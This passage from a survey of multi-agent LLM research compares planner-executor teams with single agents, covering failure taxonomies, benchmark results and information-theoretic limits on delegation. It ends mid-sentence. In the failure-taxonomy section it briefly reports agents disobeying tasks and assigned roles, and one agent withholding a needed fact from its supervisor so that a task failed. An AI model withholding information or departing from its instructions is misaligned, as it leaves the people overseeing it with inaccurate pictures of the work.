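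The executor doesn't receive the problem specification or the planner's conversation with the engineer, so each step of the plan has to make sense by itself. For this reason every step follows a fixed schema, much like the structured notes that some coding agents leave for a successor. The schema has three parts:

- The objective states what the step should achieve.
- The approach lists the modelling operations and the values they need.
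- The verification explains how to check the result.

An engineer approves the plan before the executor starts. In the tests, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer.

The surrounding program then hands the executor one step at a time. Within a step, the executor writes code, checks the result and repairs it if needed. Each time the executor moves between these activities, the program normally discards the executor's conversation and builds a new context from the current step of the plan, an inventory of the simulation model so far, and a note on progress. The full record stays on disk, and the executor can open any part of it. The system is named after the Markov property, which holds when the future depends on the past only through the present state.

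This kept the context short. It restarted at about 11,000 tokens each time and never reached 55,000, even in a run that took 1,144 model calls. Sixteen of the 18 runs gave an answer within 10% of the published value.

The errors show what a plan can miss. Eight faults passed the checks on their own step and got into the simulation model:

- Two came from the plan, which lacked a detail that a later step turned out to need. The executor had followed it faithfully.
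- Four came from the executor departing from the plan.
- Two came from steps that were each correct but conflicted with each other, like the bird and the background in Cognition's example.

The executor repaired seven of the eight errors. The eighth, a mismatch of units between steps, surfaced only when the executor extracted the results. By then it had built nearly the whole model on the error, and its attempted repair ended the run. The other failed run reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, and neither the executor's checks nor the engineer's review caught it.

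The system also had a reviewer, a model playing the engineer, which made 27 corrections across the 18 runs. All of them concerned what the simulation should represent, such as the direction of a load. Without a reviewer, the plan would have had to specify these points correctly for the simulation to be right. Lei and colleagues report no ablations (runs with one component removed) and no comparison with a simpler system, and they say that both are still needed. Their results show that an executor can do long jobs from a short context, but not that a short context makes it do them better.

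#### Executors often don't follow the plan

MarkovSim's program controls the order of the steps. A simpler design puts the whole plan in the executor's context and relies on the executor to follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that executors often depart from the plan. An executor using DeepSeek-V4 carried out the planned steps in order in 27% of runs on ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks, and in 25% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Executors followed longer plans less reliably. These percentages are rough, because two human raters agreed only modestly on whether a run had followed its plan.

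The plans also didn't help much. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 44% of tasks with no plan and 48% with a plan in its context. On SWE-bench Verified, it did slightly worse with a plan, falling from 38% to 36%.

Results improved when a program enforced the plan's structure. In one version, a planner split the task into subgoals and the program sent each to a worker, which raised success to 84% on ALFWorld and 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Another version reached 92% on ALFWorld, but it tried several plans and kept the best result, so part of its gain came from extra attempts. A model's ratings of plan quality had almost no correlation with success, so better-looking plans didn't explain the differences. A plan therefore seems to help much more when something other than the executor's own judgement ensures that its steps are carried out.

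### Learning when to divide a task

In all these systems, the developer decides in advance to include a planner, whereas GraphPlanner, from Feng and colleagues, learns whether to use one. At each step, a small neural network chooses a role (planner, executor or summariser) and one of several language models to fill it. The sequence of roles can't begin with a summariser, must end with an executor, and can include the planner only a limited number of times.

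The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries choices and receives a numerical reward. Each call to a model adds −αC to the reward, where C is the cost of the call and α sets how much cost matters. The last call also adds U, the score of the final answer. Calling a planner therefore increases the total reward only if it raises U by more than α times the extra cost.

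GraphPlanner sends the question "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" to one executor. It uses a planner, three executors, a summariser and a final executor to work out the total price of four notebooks and three pens ($18), which seems excessive for such simple arithmetic.

GraphPlanner's executor receives more information than MarkovSim's. Besides its own part of the question, it gets the original question and the answers to related parts, so it may detect a condition that the planner dropped. Including the original question adds little text to the prompt when it is only a sentence or two. The summariser gets only the question it has to answer, the answers it has to combine, and an instruction to preserve all important details.

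GraphPlanner averaged 63.6% accuracy across five groups of tasks, compared with 54.3% for the best system that sent each question to a single model. However, GraphPlanner made about eight calls per question and cost more than four times as much. On common-sense questions it scored 78.0%, below the 82.7% of one of the single-call systems. The models were mostly small open ones, and each task had only about 50 test questions.

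Feng and colleagues also ran GraphPlanner with two fixed workflows, in which it could choose the models but not the roles. These averaged 58.6% and 60.4% accuracy. When GraphPlanner could also choose the roles, and so decide whether to divide each question, it was 3.2 points more accurate than the better fixed workflow, at about 40% of the cost.

The study's ablations mostly concern the network that makes the choices. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the network's record of past runs or replaced its design with standard alternatives. Adding two more roles, a thinker and a verifier, raised accuracy in mathematics from 67.0% to 70.5% and made less difference elsewhere. None of the ablations removes the planner or the summariser, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

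## Failure records and comparisons of whole systems

When several agents share a task and get it wrong, the final score doesn't show which of them made the mistake, or whether a single agent would have made it too. Some researchers have read the logs of multi-agent runs to find out what went wrong. Others have given the same tasks to single agents and to teams and compared the results.

### What goes wrong in multi-agent runs

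In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied runs of seven open-source frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, the simulated software companies from 2023. Six annotators read 150 logs without a ready-made list of failures. They grouped similar problems into types and revised the definitions until different annotators labelled the same log in nearly the same way, with agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label 1,642 runs with the resulting 14 types.

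| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design, earlier called specification | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
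| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of all labelled failures, so they don't show how often a run fails. An earlier version of the study gave 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups, and later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote those figures.

Withholding information was the rarest type, but it occurred almost only in runs that failed. In one case, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an account using an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins and the task both failed.

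In five of the 14 types, an agent loses information, withholds it, ignores it or fails to ask for it. Together they make up only about 15% of the labelled failures. The true share is probably higher, because a missing detail can look like a different failure in the log. If a planner doesn't mention that the traveller's ticket is non-refundable and an executor looks up the wrong rule, someone reading the log might well conclude that the executor disobeyed the task. Qi and colleagues warn that an error becomes harder to trace as it passes from agent to agent.

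Some of the failures were easy to fix. Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role instructions so that the senior agent had the final say, which raised its success rate on small programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Checking the finished program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. They used the same model throughout, so part of the problem was how ChatDev organised its agents.

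The rates are out of date because the runs used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, but the list of types has remained more useful. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used it to analyse teams running on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that failed at verification because the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

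Some types of failure depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that each keep a private context, whereas the agents in the runs behind the original list shared a planner and a workspace. It drops three of the original types, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, on the grounds that they presuppose a shared process. This seems partly a matter of definition, since an agent with a private context can still repeat its own steps. Other failures, such as not asking for clarification, become more acute. The study also adds new problems, such as an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs.

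### Plans that fail although every step succeeds

A log may contain no visible error even when the final answer is wrong. Suppose the planner in the airline example sends six executors to the airlines' websites, and each finds the right page and reports it accurately. If the traveller bought the ticket through an agency whose own terms decide the refund, the answer is still wrong, because the plan didn't include checking those terms.

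Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, trace such failures to a planner's unjustified confidence in its plan. They compare J(π | I), the planner's judgement of whether plan π will work given the information I it has so far, with E(π | φ), whether the plan can in fact work given the complete facts φ. The planner is miscalibrated when the two disagree. Execution produces no error signal, so a system that only retries failed steps won't detect the problem, and the planner may repeat the mistake in a later plan.

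Their remedy gives three agents different memories. The planner's memory holds the plans that failed, the diagnoser's holds those that worked, and the executor's holds the full record. The planner proposes several plans, and each agent scores them, then predicts how the other two would score them. The system prefers plans whose scores stay stable across these viewpoints. It also records the cases in which the planner had favoured a different plan, to guide later rounds.

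This raised success rates by an average of 9.75% across six benchmarks. Stability is only indirect evidence that a plan will work, since agents that share a false belief will agree on a bad plan. The viewpoints are also less varied than they might seem, because an agent predicting another's score adopts the other's role description but still uses its own memory.

### Five designs on the same tasks

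Failure logs don't show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
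- In a centralised team, a planner assigns work to executors and combines their results over several rounds.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other and try to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a planner, but its executors can also exchange messages directly.

The researchers gave every design the same tools and prompts and matched the reasoning budgets. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and task across six benchmarks (one older model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the team designs.

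| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Planner and executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many documents) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
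| PlanCraft (making objects in *Minecraft*) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all six benchmarks and four team designs, the average change was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses. In the finance tasks, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. One executor could study regulatory news, another a company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and the planner then combined their findings.

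PlanCraft tasks don't divide in this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into place and crafts the wall. In the team version, a planner assigned the recipe to one executor, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was needed, because looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a three-step task. All four team designs did at least 39% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft. The 70% loss was for the independent agents, whose success rate fell to 17.0%.

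The budgets were only partly matched. Kim and colleagues report matched reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial, but they also report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a planner with executors. The two designs had almost the same average success rate, so the planner and executors together must have used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps on messages. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the gains on finance, and it makes the losses on PlanCraft more striking.

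#### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the 45% figure comes from an estimate of how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's score, and that estimate did not pass their strictest statistical check. The result that did pass is that a single agent's score predicts the scores of the other designs, which may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

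The 45% threshold is a rule of thumb that fails in both directions. On Terminal-Bench, a planner with executors did worse than single agents, even though the single agents scored well below 45%. Debating agents improved on single agents by 5.6% on Workbench, where single agents scored well above the threshold. The rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each of those tests used only 20 tasks.

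The researchers also fitted a formula to predict success from the model, the task and the design. It picked the best design for 87% of combinations held out from the fitting, compared with 20% for guessing. It predicted the success rate itself much less well, explaining 37.3% of the variance. A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

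#### How errors spread under each design

Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, by the study's estimate, compared with 7.8 times for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for a planner with executors. These figures estimate, from the text of the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The single agent already failed about half the time, and the teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high. Once the researchers accounted for their other measurements, the amplification figure had no significant effect on success.

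One kind of error was context omission, in which an agent fails to use a fact that is already established. Its rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for debating agents and 8.3% for a planner with executors. Kim and colleagues think the rate was lowest with a planner because it cross-checks what the executors return, which would mean that a planner can catch omissions as well as cause them. However, the trials were short, so there was little information for notes on the work to leave out.

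Adding channels between agents increased coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The failure rate was 1.8% with a planner and executors, and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where executors also messaged each other.

#### Team size and the choice of models

Kim and colleagues found that larger teams take more turns. They fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n with the formula T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. They argue that beyond three or four agents, each agent's share of a fixed budget is too small for it to reason well. But in their test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

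Other studies found different best team sizes. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team of five agents with three rounds of work did better than a team of seven with five rounds, and larger teams were no more consistent from one run to the next. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though token use does not measure quality. The best number of agents probably depends on how many separate parts the task has.

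It also matters whether the planner or the executors get the better model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that strong executors with a weak planner beat weak executors with a strong planner in all three model families. Anthropic's Research system used the stronger model, Opus 4, as planner and Sonnet 4 as executor, though the gap between them was probably smaller than the gaps in this test. Mixing models can save money, but in a further set of mixed teams, those with a planner were on average 12.6 points less accurate than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

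### A simple vote against six automated frameworks

Kim and colleagues' independent agents had no way of catching a wrong answer, because the program only joined their outputs. Voting is a way to catch wrong answers that takes little computation. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, put each question to the same model five times and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. They compared this with six frameworks that design or select a team automatically. Two of these, ADAS and AFlow, use practice questions to search for a good design. The others include MAS-Zero, which redesigns the team for each question, and DyLAN, which picks the most useful agents from a group with different roles.

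The vote beat all six frameworks on all four standard benchmarks with GPT-4o, and on three of the four with GPT-5. The table compares the vote with the highest-scoring framework on each test and gives the cost of the runs.

| Benchmark (GPT-5) | Vote among five answers | Best of the six frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) |
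| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) |

The frameworks could cost far more than this. ADAS cost $832 on GPQA-Diamond and scored 85.2%. Part of that money paid for the search for a design, and a user could spread that part over many later questions. The comparison also slightly favours the vote, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report the vote's best score from several sets of runs. Sometimes a framework beat the vote. DyLAN with the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.7% on GPQA-Diamond, against 71.5% for the vote, at less than half the cost. Still, a developer who picks one of these frameworks without knowing which will suit the task should expect to do worse than with the vote.

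The researchers found that many of the frameworks' teams were effectively taking a vote. Half of AFlow's 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Replacing DyLAN's physicist, chemist and biologist with identical general assistants raised accuracy on science questions from 53.4% to 54.4%. MAS-Zero ran several rounds of redesign, but its final checker tended to choose one of the earliest answers.

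#### The task with long price tables

These benchmarks may not suit teams. To test this, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. In some problems, every investor has sold shares in one company but not yet bought them, and the question is who could have bought them earliest, or latest, and still reached a given total profit or loss on their trades. In the others, every investor has bought the shares but not yet sold them, and the question is about the selling date.

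In one problem, George has sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84. His other trades earned $957.00, and the target is a 1% profit overall. If P is the profit on the other trades, C their cost, n the number of shares sold, s the selling price and r the target rate, the highest price b he can pay is

b = (P + ns − rC) / (n(1 + r)).

For George, rC is $526.27, so b is $189.67. The system has to check the price table for days when the price was at or below $189.67, do the same for the other investors using their own values of b, and compare the dates. One investor's calculation doesn't depend on another's, so the work is easy to divide.

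The automated frameworks still did little better than the vote. With GPT-5, the vote scored 57.0% and the best framework about 63%, at nearly twice the cost. The researchers then designed a team by hand, which worked as follows:

1. One agent reads the problem and fills in a fixed form with the investors' names, the target and the rule for choosing the winner. It does no arithmetic.
2. An ordinary Python program starts a separate chain of work for each investor, all at the same time.
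3. In each chain, an extractor agent finds the trades and prices needed, and a calculator agent receives only those extracts and works out the profit and the required price.
4. The program compares the investors' dates and picks the winner.

| Model | Vote among five answers | Expert design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |

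The expert design divided the problem into parts, whereas many of the automated teams had several agents attempt the same problem and then chose among their answers. Each of those agents still had to do the whole long calculation. The expert design also left the handoffs and the final comparison to a program, which can't drop an investor or misread a date that it has received correctly. The notes between agents could be short without losing anything important, because the researchers knew in advance which facts the next step would need.

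That advance knowledge limits what the result proves. The people who designed the team had also designed the task, while the automated frameworks had to work on any task. Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't test the parts of their design separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using a program to coordinate it. A single agent with the same program might also have done well. It is also unclear how much shorter contexts mattered. The researchers describe the price tables as more than 50,000 tokens long, but their statistics, estimated from word counts, put the average problem at about 4,300 tokens.

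GPT-4o gained nothing because it kept making mistakes within the steps, both in finding figures and in calculating with them. Suppose a problem has four investors and each needs three steps. A model that gets 99.7% of steps right will get all 12 right about 96% of the time, but one that gets 90% right will do so only 28% of the time. Splitting up the work gives a weak model shorter problems, but it can still get them wrong. GPT-4o's scores were no better than guessing, since naming one of the investors at random would be right about a quarter of the time with the mix of problems in this data set.

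Anchan and Sen argue that a single theoretical model can explain both the automated teams' failure and the expert team's success by comparing the errors caused by long contexts with those caused by handoffs. They also cite tests by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent did better than teams with the same reasoning budget.

Teams designed for a specific task still have an advantage with newer models. In *Unified-MAS* (2026), hand-designed teams running on Gemini 3 Flash averaged 41.0 across four specialised benchmarks, while the automated framework MAS-Zero averaged 36.9 and cost about six times as much. A model then wrote agents for each field, such as law or medicine, to replace the general-purpose ones in the automated frameworks. The frameworks' scores rose and their costs fell, which suggests that they had lacked suitable agents more than a better way of arranging them.

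## The proof that delegation cannot beat one fully informed agent

Each comparison of whole systems depends on the models, tasks and budgets the researchers chose. In 2026, two groups used information theory to argue more generally that a team of agents can't do better than one agent with all the same information. A theorem from 2025 rests on different assumptions, so it doesn't contradict this result, even though it shows a team's advantage growing without limit as tasks get longer.

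### What a note can contain

Let Y be the correct answer to a task, H the full record of some work on it, and M a note that an agent writes using only H. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures, in bits, how much a reader of H learns about Y. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. The data processing inequality is

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H).

A note can't contain more information about the answer than the record it came from. Rewording the note or passing it through more agents can't increase that amount.

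For example, suppose someone has left a key in one of eight equally likely rooms, and Y is the room. Identifying it takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The record names the room, so I(Y; H) = 3. The note gives only which half of the building the room is in, so I(Y; M) = 1. The loss is

I(Y; H | M) = I(Y; H) − I(Y; M) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

The expression on the left is the information about Y that the record would still give someone who had read the note. That person has four rooms left to choose from, so their best guess is right one time in four, while someone with the record is always right.

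Losses add up along a chain of notes. If a first note narrows the search to two rooms, and a second note written from it identifies only the correct half of the building, each handoff loses one bit. But the lost information doesn't always matter. If the next agent only has to choose between two entrances, one for each half of the building, the one-bit note contains everything it needs.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) connect information to performance by observing that an agent with the record could write the same note, put the record aside and answer exactly as the note's reader would. The lowest error rate possible with the record is therefore never higher than the lowest possible with the note.

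### A network of delegated decisions

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend this argument to whole teams. They model a team as a network of agents connected by one-way links, with no loops. All the agents may see a common signal, such as the user's request. Each may also receive a private signal from outside, such as a web page returned by a search. The agents send messages along the links, and the last one chooses an action A. The loss ℓ(A, Y) depends on that action and the correct answer Y.

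The researchers compare the team with an ideal central decision maker that sees the common signal and every private signal. If V is the lowest expected loss achievable with all those signals, then for any such network

E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V,

where E means the average over all cases. Messages between agents can't lower the loss below V, because agents make them from signals that the centre already has.

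In the airline example, the pages that the six executors find are private signals. The ideal centre reads all of them, so it knows that the doctor's letter must be dated before departure, even if an executor's note omits this. The theorem doesn't apply if an executor can search a database that the central agent can't, because the team then has new information. Ao and colleagues show that an extra signal can't worsen the best achievable result and, unless it is redundant, improves it for some decisions. A reviewer therefore adds information if it runs a program and sees it crash, but not if it only rereads the code.

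They also calculate exactly how much worse an agent does with the note than with the record under logarithmic scoring, where an agent gives a probability for each possible answer and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. An ideal reader of the note has an expected penalty I(Y; H | M) higher than an ideal reader of the record. In the key example, the record's reader gives the correct room a probability of 1 and has no penalty. The note's reader gives it 1/4, for a penalty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the loss calculated above.

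Unlike a language model, the ideal centre can read any amount of text and draws every correct conclusion from it. If the record gives the room in a cipher, it still contains all 3 bits in the theorem's sense. But a real agent that can't break the cipher would do better with a one-bit note from an agent that had broken it. The theorem limits how well either design can do, but doesn't determine which real system comes closer to that limit.

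The proof also leaves out time. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) examines how many reasoning steps must happen in sequence. For some tasks a team can reduce this number, but only by communicating more. If a team can solve a task with a fixed amount of communication regardless of input size, a single agent can also solve it in a fixed number of steps.

### Passing exam questions along a chain

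Ao and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Design, using GPT-4.1 mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 90.7% |
| Chain of two agents | 41.2% |
| Chain of three agents | 43.5% |
| Chain of five agents | 22.5% |

With another model, o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9% for a single agent to 37.0% for a chain of three.

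The losses are this large mainly because of how the researchers designed the chains. Only the first agent saw the question, and in the chain of three, the researchers told it to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it. The second agent saw only this analysis, and the third saw only what the second wrote. A developer is unlikely to forbid an executor to report its answer, so these figures show how bad a handoff can be but are a poor guide to the usual loss.

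In another version, the agents passed on a probability for each of the four options instead of prose. On 50 of the questions, a chain of three agents scored 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more structured format. But giving probabilities also amounts to giving an answer, which the first agent in the prose chain wasn't allowed to do. The chain still did worse than the single agent, perhaps partly because the agent giving probabilities had to write them down without reasoning, while the single agent could think step by step.

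The effect of new information was clearer. The researchers invented 200 entities, so the model had no prior information about them, and asked questions about them. A single agent scored 24.3% without a look-up tool and 82.7% with one. On the MMLU questions, most of which the model could already answer, access to Wikipedia didn't help, and accuracy was 87.2%. Both tests used a single agent, so the gain on the invented entities came entirely from the tool. A team has this advantage over a single agent only if it has access to information that the single agent lacks.

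### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela tested more realistic teams on two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue. A multi-hop question requires several linked facts, such as who founded a company, where that person was born and which river runs through the town. The MuSiQue questions in the study each required four such facts. The models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

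Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a team had to share among its agents. In the main team design, a planner split the question into steps, a separate agent worked on each step in turn, and a final agent gave the answer. The researchers also tested four other designs, including a debate between two agents. The table gives average accuracy over both sets of questions and four models (two of them versions of Gemini 2.5).

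| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner and step-by-step agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. Most of the teams' lead at that limit came from the Gemini models, for which the limit is only a guide and which wrote more reasoning when a team called them several times. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had a higher average than any of the five team designs.

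The single agent's lead over the best team was tiny at 10,000 tokens, but it also used less of its allowance. With Qwen3 on MuSiQue, the single agent averaged 1,462 thinking tokens and debate averaged 4,465. Debate won in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at the 10,000-token limit, it scored 45.8%, compared with 42.8% for the single agent.

The handoffs in the main team design lost much less information than those in Ao and colleagues' chains. Every agent working on a step saw the original question, the whole plan and the results of earlier steps, so it lacked only the reasoning behind those results. The team still lost some correct answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 124 questions right that the team got wrong. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team got 72 questions right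 that the single agent got wrong, and in 9 of those the single agent had mentioned the correct answer and then dropped it.

These tests don't show how the designs compare on long jobs. The questions were short and the agents had no tools, so a single agent's context held little irrelevant material, and starting with a fresh context would have helped little.

#### What happens when the single agent's context is corrupted

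Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. If the agent effectively works from a degraded version of the record, the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that this version contains more information about the answer than a note written from the original.

To test this, the researchers ran Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens and damaged the model's written reasoning before it produced an answer. The single agent did better than the step-by-step team when they masked 30% of the text or replaced it with random tokens, but worse when they did this to 70%.

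The single agent was still slightly ahead at the highest level of deletion, and it stayed ahead at every level when the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Of the four kinds of damage, these sentences are the closest to ordinary context dilution, since an agent's context rarely fills with random words. The experiment therefore shows that enough corruption can make a team the better choice, but not that a long context usually does. If accuracy falls as the context grows, the better design depends on whether fresh contexts prevent more errors than the handoffs cause, which Anchan and Sen measured on a bookkeeping task.

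### A theorem that favours teams

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach a very different conclusion. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of sequential steps, and its width w, the number of different skills each step needs. If a model applies each skill correctly with probability q, it gets a step right with probability s = q^w. A single agent completes the task with probability s^d.

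In their team, N agents attempt every step. If at least one of them gets it right, a selector picks the correct answer with probability r. The team's chance of success is then

[r(1 − (1 − s)^N)]^d.

The paper's definition puts r outside the power, but its proofs use this version, as Anchan and Sen point out.

Suppose s is 0.9, the team has three agents and r is 0.95. Over 10 steps, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 59%, which is 1.7 times as often. Over 50 steps, the rates are 0.5% and 7%, so the team succeeds 14 times as often. The ratio grows without limit as the task gets deeper, although both systems become almost certain to fail. Greater width also increases the ratio, but at a fixed depth it can't exceed (rN)^d, because N attempts at a step are at most N times as likely to succeed as one attempt.

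The theorem applies only if the team is better than the single agent at each step. With the same selector and a model that gets 97% of steps right, the team would do worse, and its disadvantage would grow with depth.

Tang and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B to compare debating teams with a single agent on generated mathematics problems and short pieces of writing that had to include certain keywords. The teams' advantage grew with both depth and width, and depth had the larger effect. The researchers acknowledge that the teams also used more computation, and they did not match the budgets.

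#### The gain comes from repeated attempts

Anchan and Sen reply that this theorem isn't about dividing a task, because every agent attempts every step and none has a separate part to hand over. The single agent is as accurate at each step as each member of the team, so a long context doesn't hurt it. The whole gain comes from making N attempts at each step. A single agent that made three attempts at every step and used the same selector would have the same chance of success as the team in the example.

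The formula also treats the attempts as independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. Suppose s is still 0.9 and the selector is perfect. With three independent attempts at each step, the team completes 50 steps about 95% of the time. If the three attempts at a step succeed or fail together half the time and are independent otherwise, the completion rate falls to about 7.5%.

The unlimited growth also requires the selector to correct errors after every step. If the selector can choose only among finished answers, a team of N agents can succeed at most rN times as often as a single agent, however deep the task is. With three agents and r at 0.95, the limit is 2.85 times. The debaters in the experiments worked on whole problems, so the results don't directly test the step-by-step selection in the theorem.

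Debate seems to lose its advantage when other methods get the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports more than 5,500 runs with 23 open models on five tasks. Debate beat a single attempt, but a vote among independent attempts did at least as well on the same computing budget. According to Anchan and Sen's analysis, a vote among enough attempts also beats one agent thinking for longer if the attempts share fewer mistakes than the agent would still make with unlimited thinking.

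### When a short note is enough

The ideal centre gains nothing from a shorter context, but a real model may. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, build this into their account. They first prove that a team with no limit on the length of its notes can reproduce any single agent's result, by passing on the full record each time. With limited notes, they define the gain from a handoff as

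gain = R − βΔ.

R is the amount of information the note removes from the next agent's context, and Δ is the part the agent needed, which corresponds to the two bits lost in the key example. The weight β is larger for stronger models because the researchers expect them to use a full record better and so lose more when details are missing.

To test this, they compared a team to a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks but kept its full context. The table shows the team's advantage in percentage points for three sets of results, with the models ordered by strength.

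| Task | What the notes must contain | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| TravelPlanner (traveller's requirements) | Details of the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | Exact identifiers, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The team always did better on ALFWorld, where a note of a few words is enough, and always did worse on Workbench, where the next agent needs many exact details. On TravelPlanner, the notes helped the two weaker models and badly hurt the strongest. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't confirm the formula, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure β. They estimated how much the notes had to contain from the nature of each task.

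The single agent in these comparisons was also handicapped by having to follow the planner's list of subtasks. On ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, a single agent that didn't have to follow the list scored 90.3%, slightly better than the team's 89.5%.

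## The ledger experiment: when splitting a long task pays

Anchan and Sen built a theory of when fresh contexts prevent more errors than handoffs cause, and tested it on a bookkeeping task. The theory uses quantities that a developer can measure by running the agents.

### Adding up the risk of failure

The theory treats a task as a chain of L steps, such as a ledger of L transactions, in which one failed step spoils the result. If ε(c) is the chance that a step fails when the context holds c tokens, the log-loss of that step is

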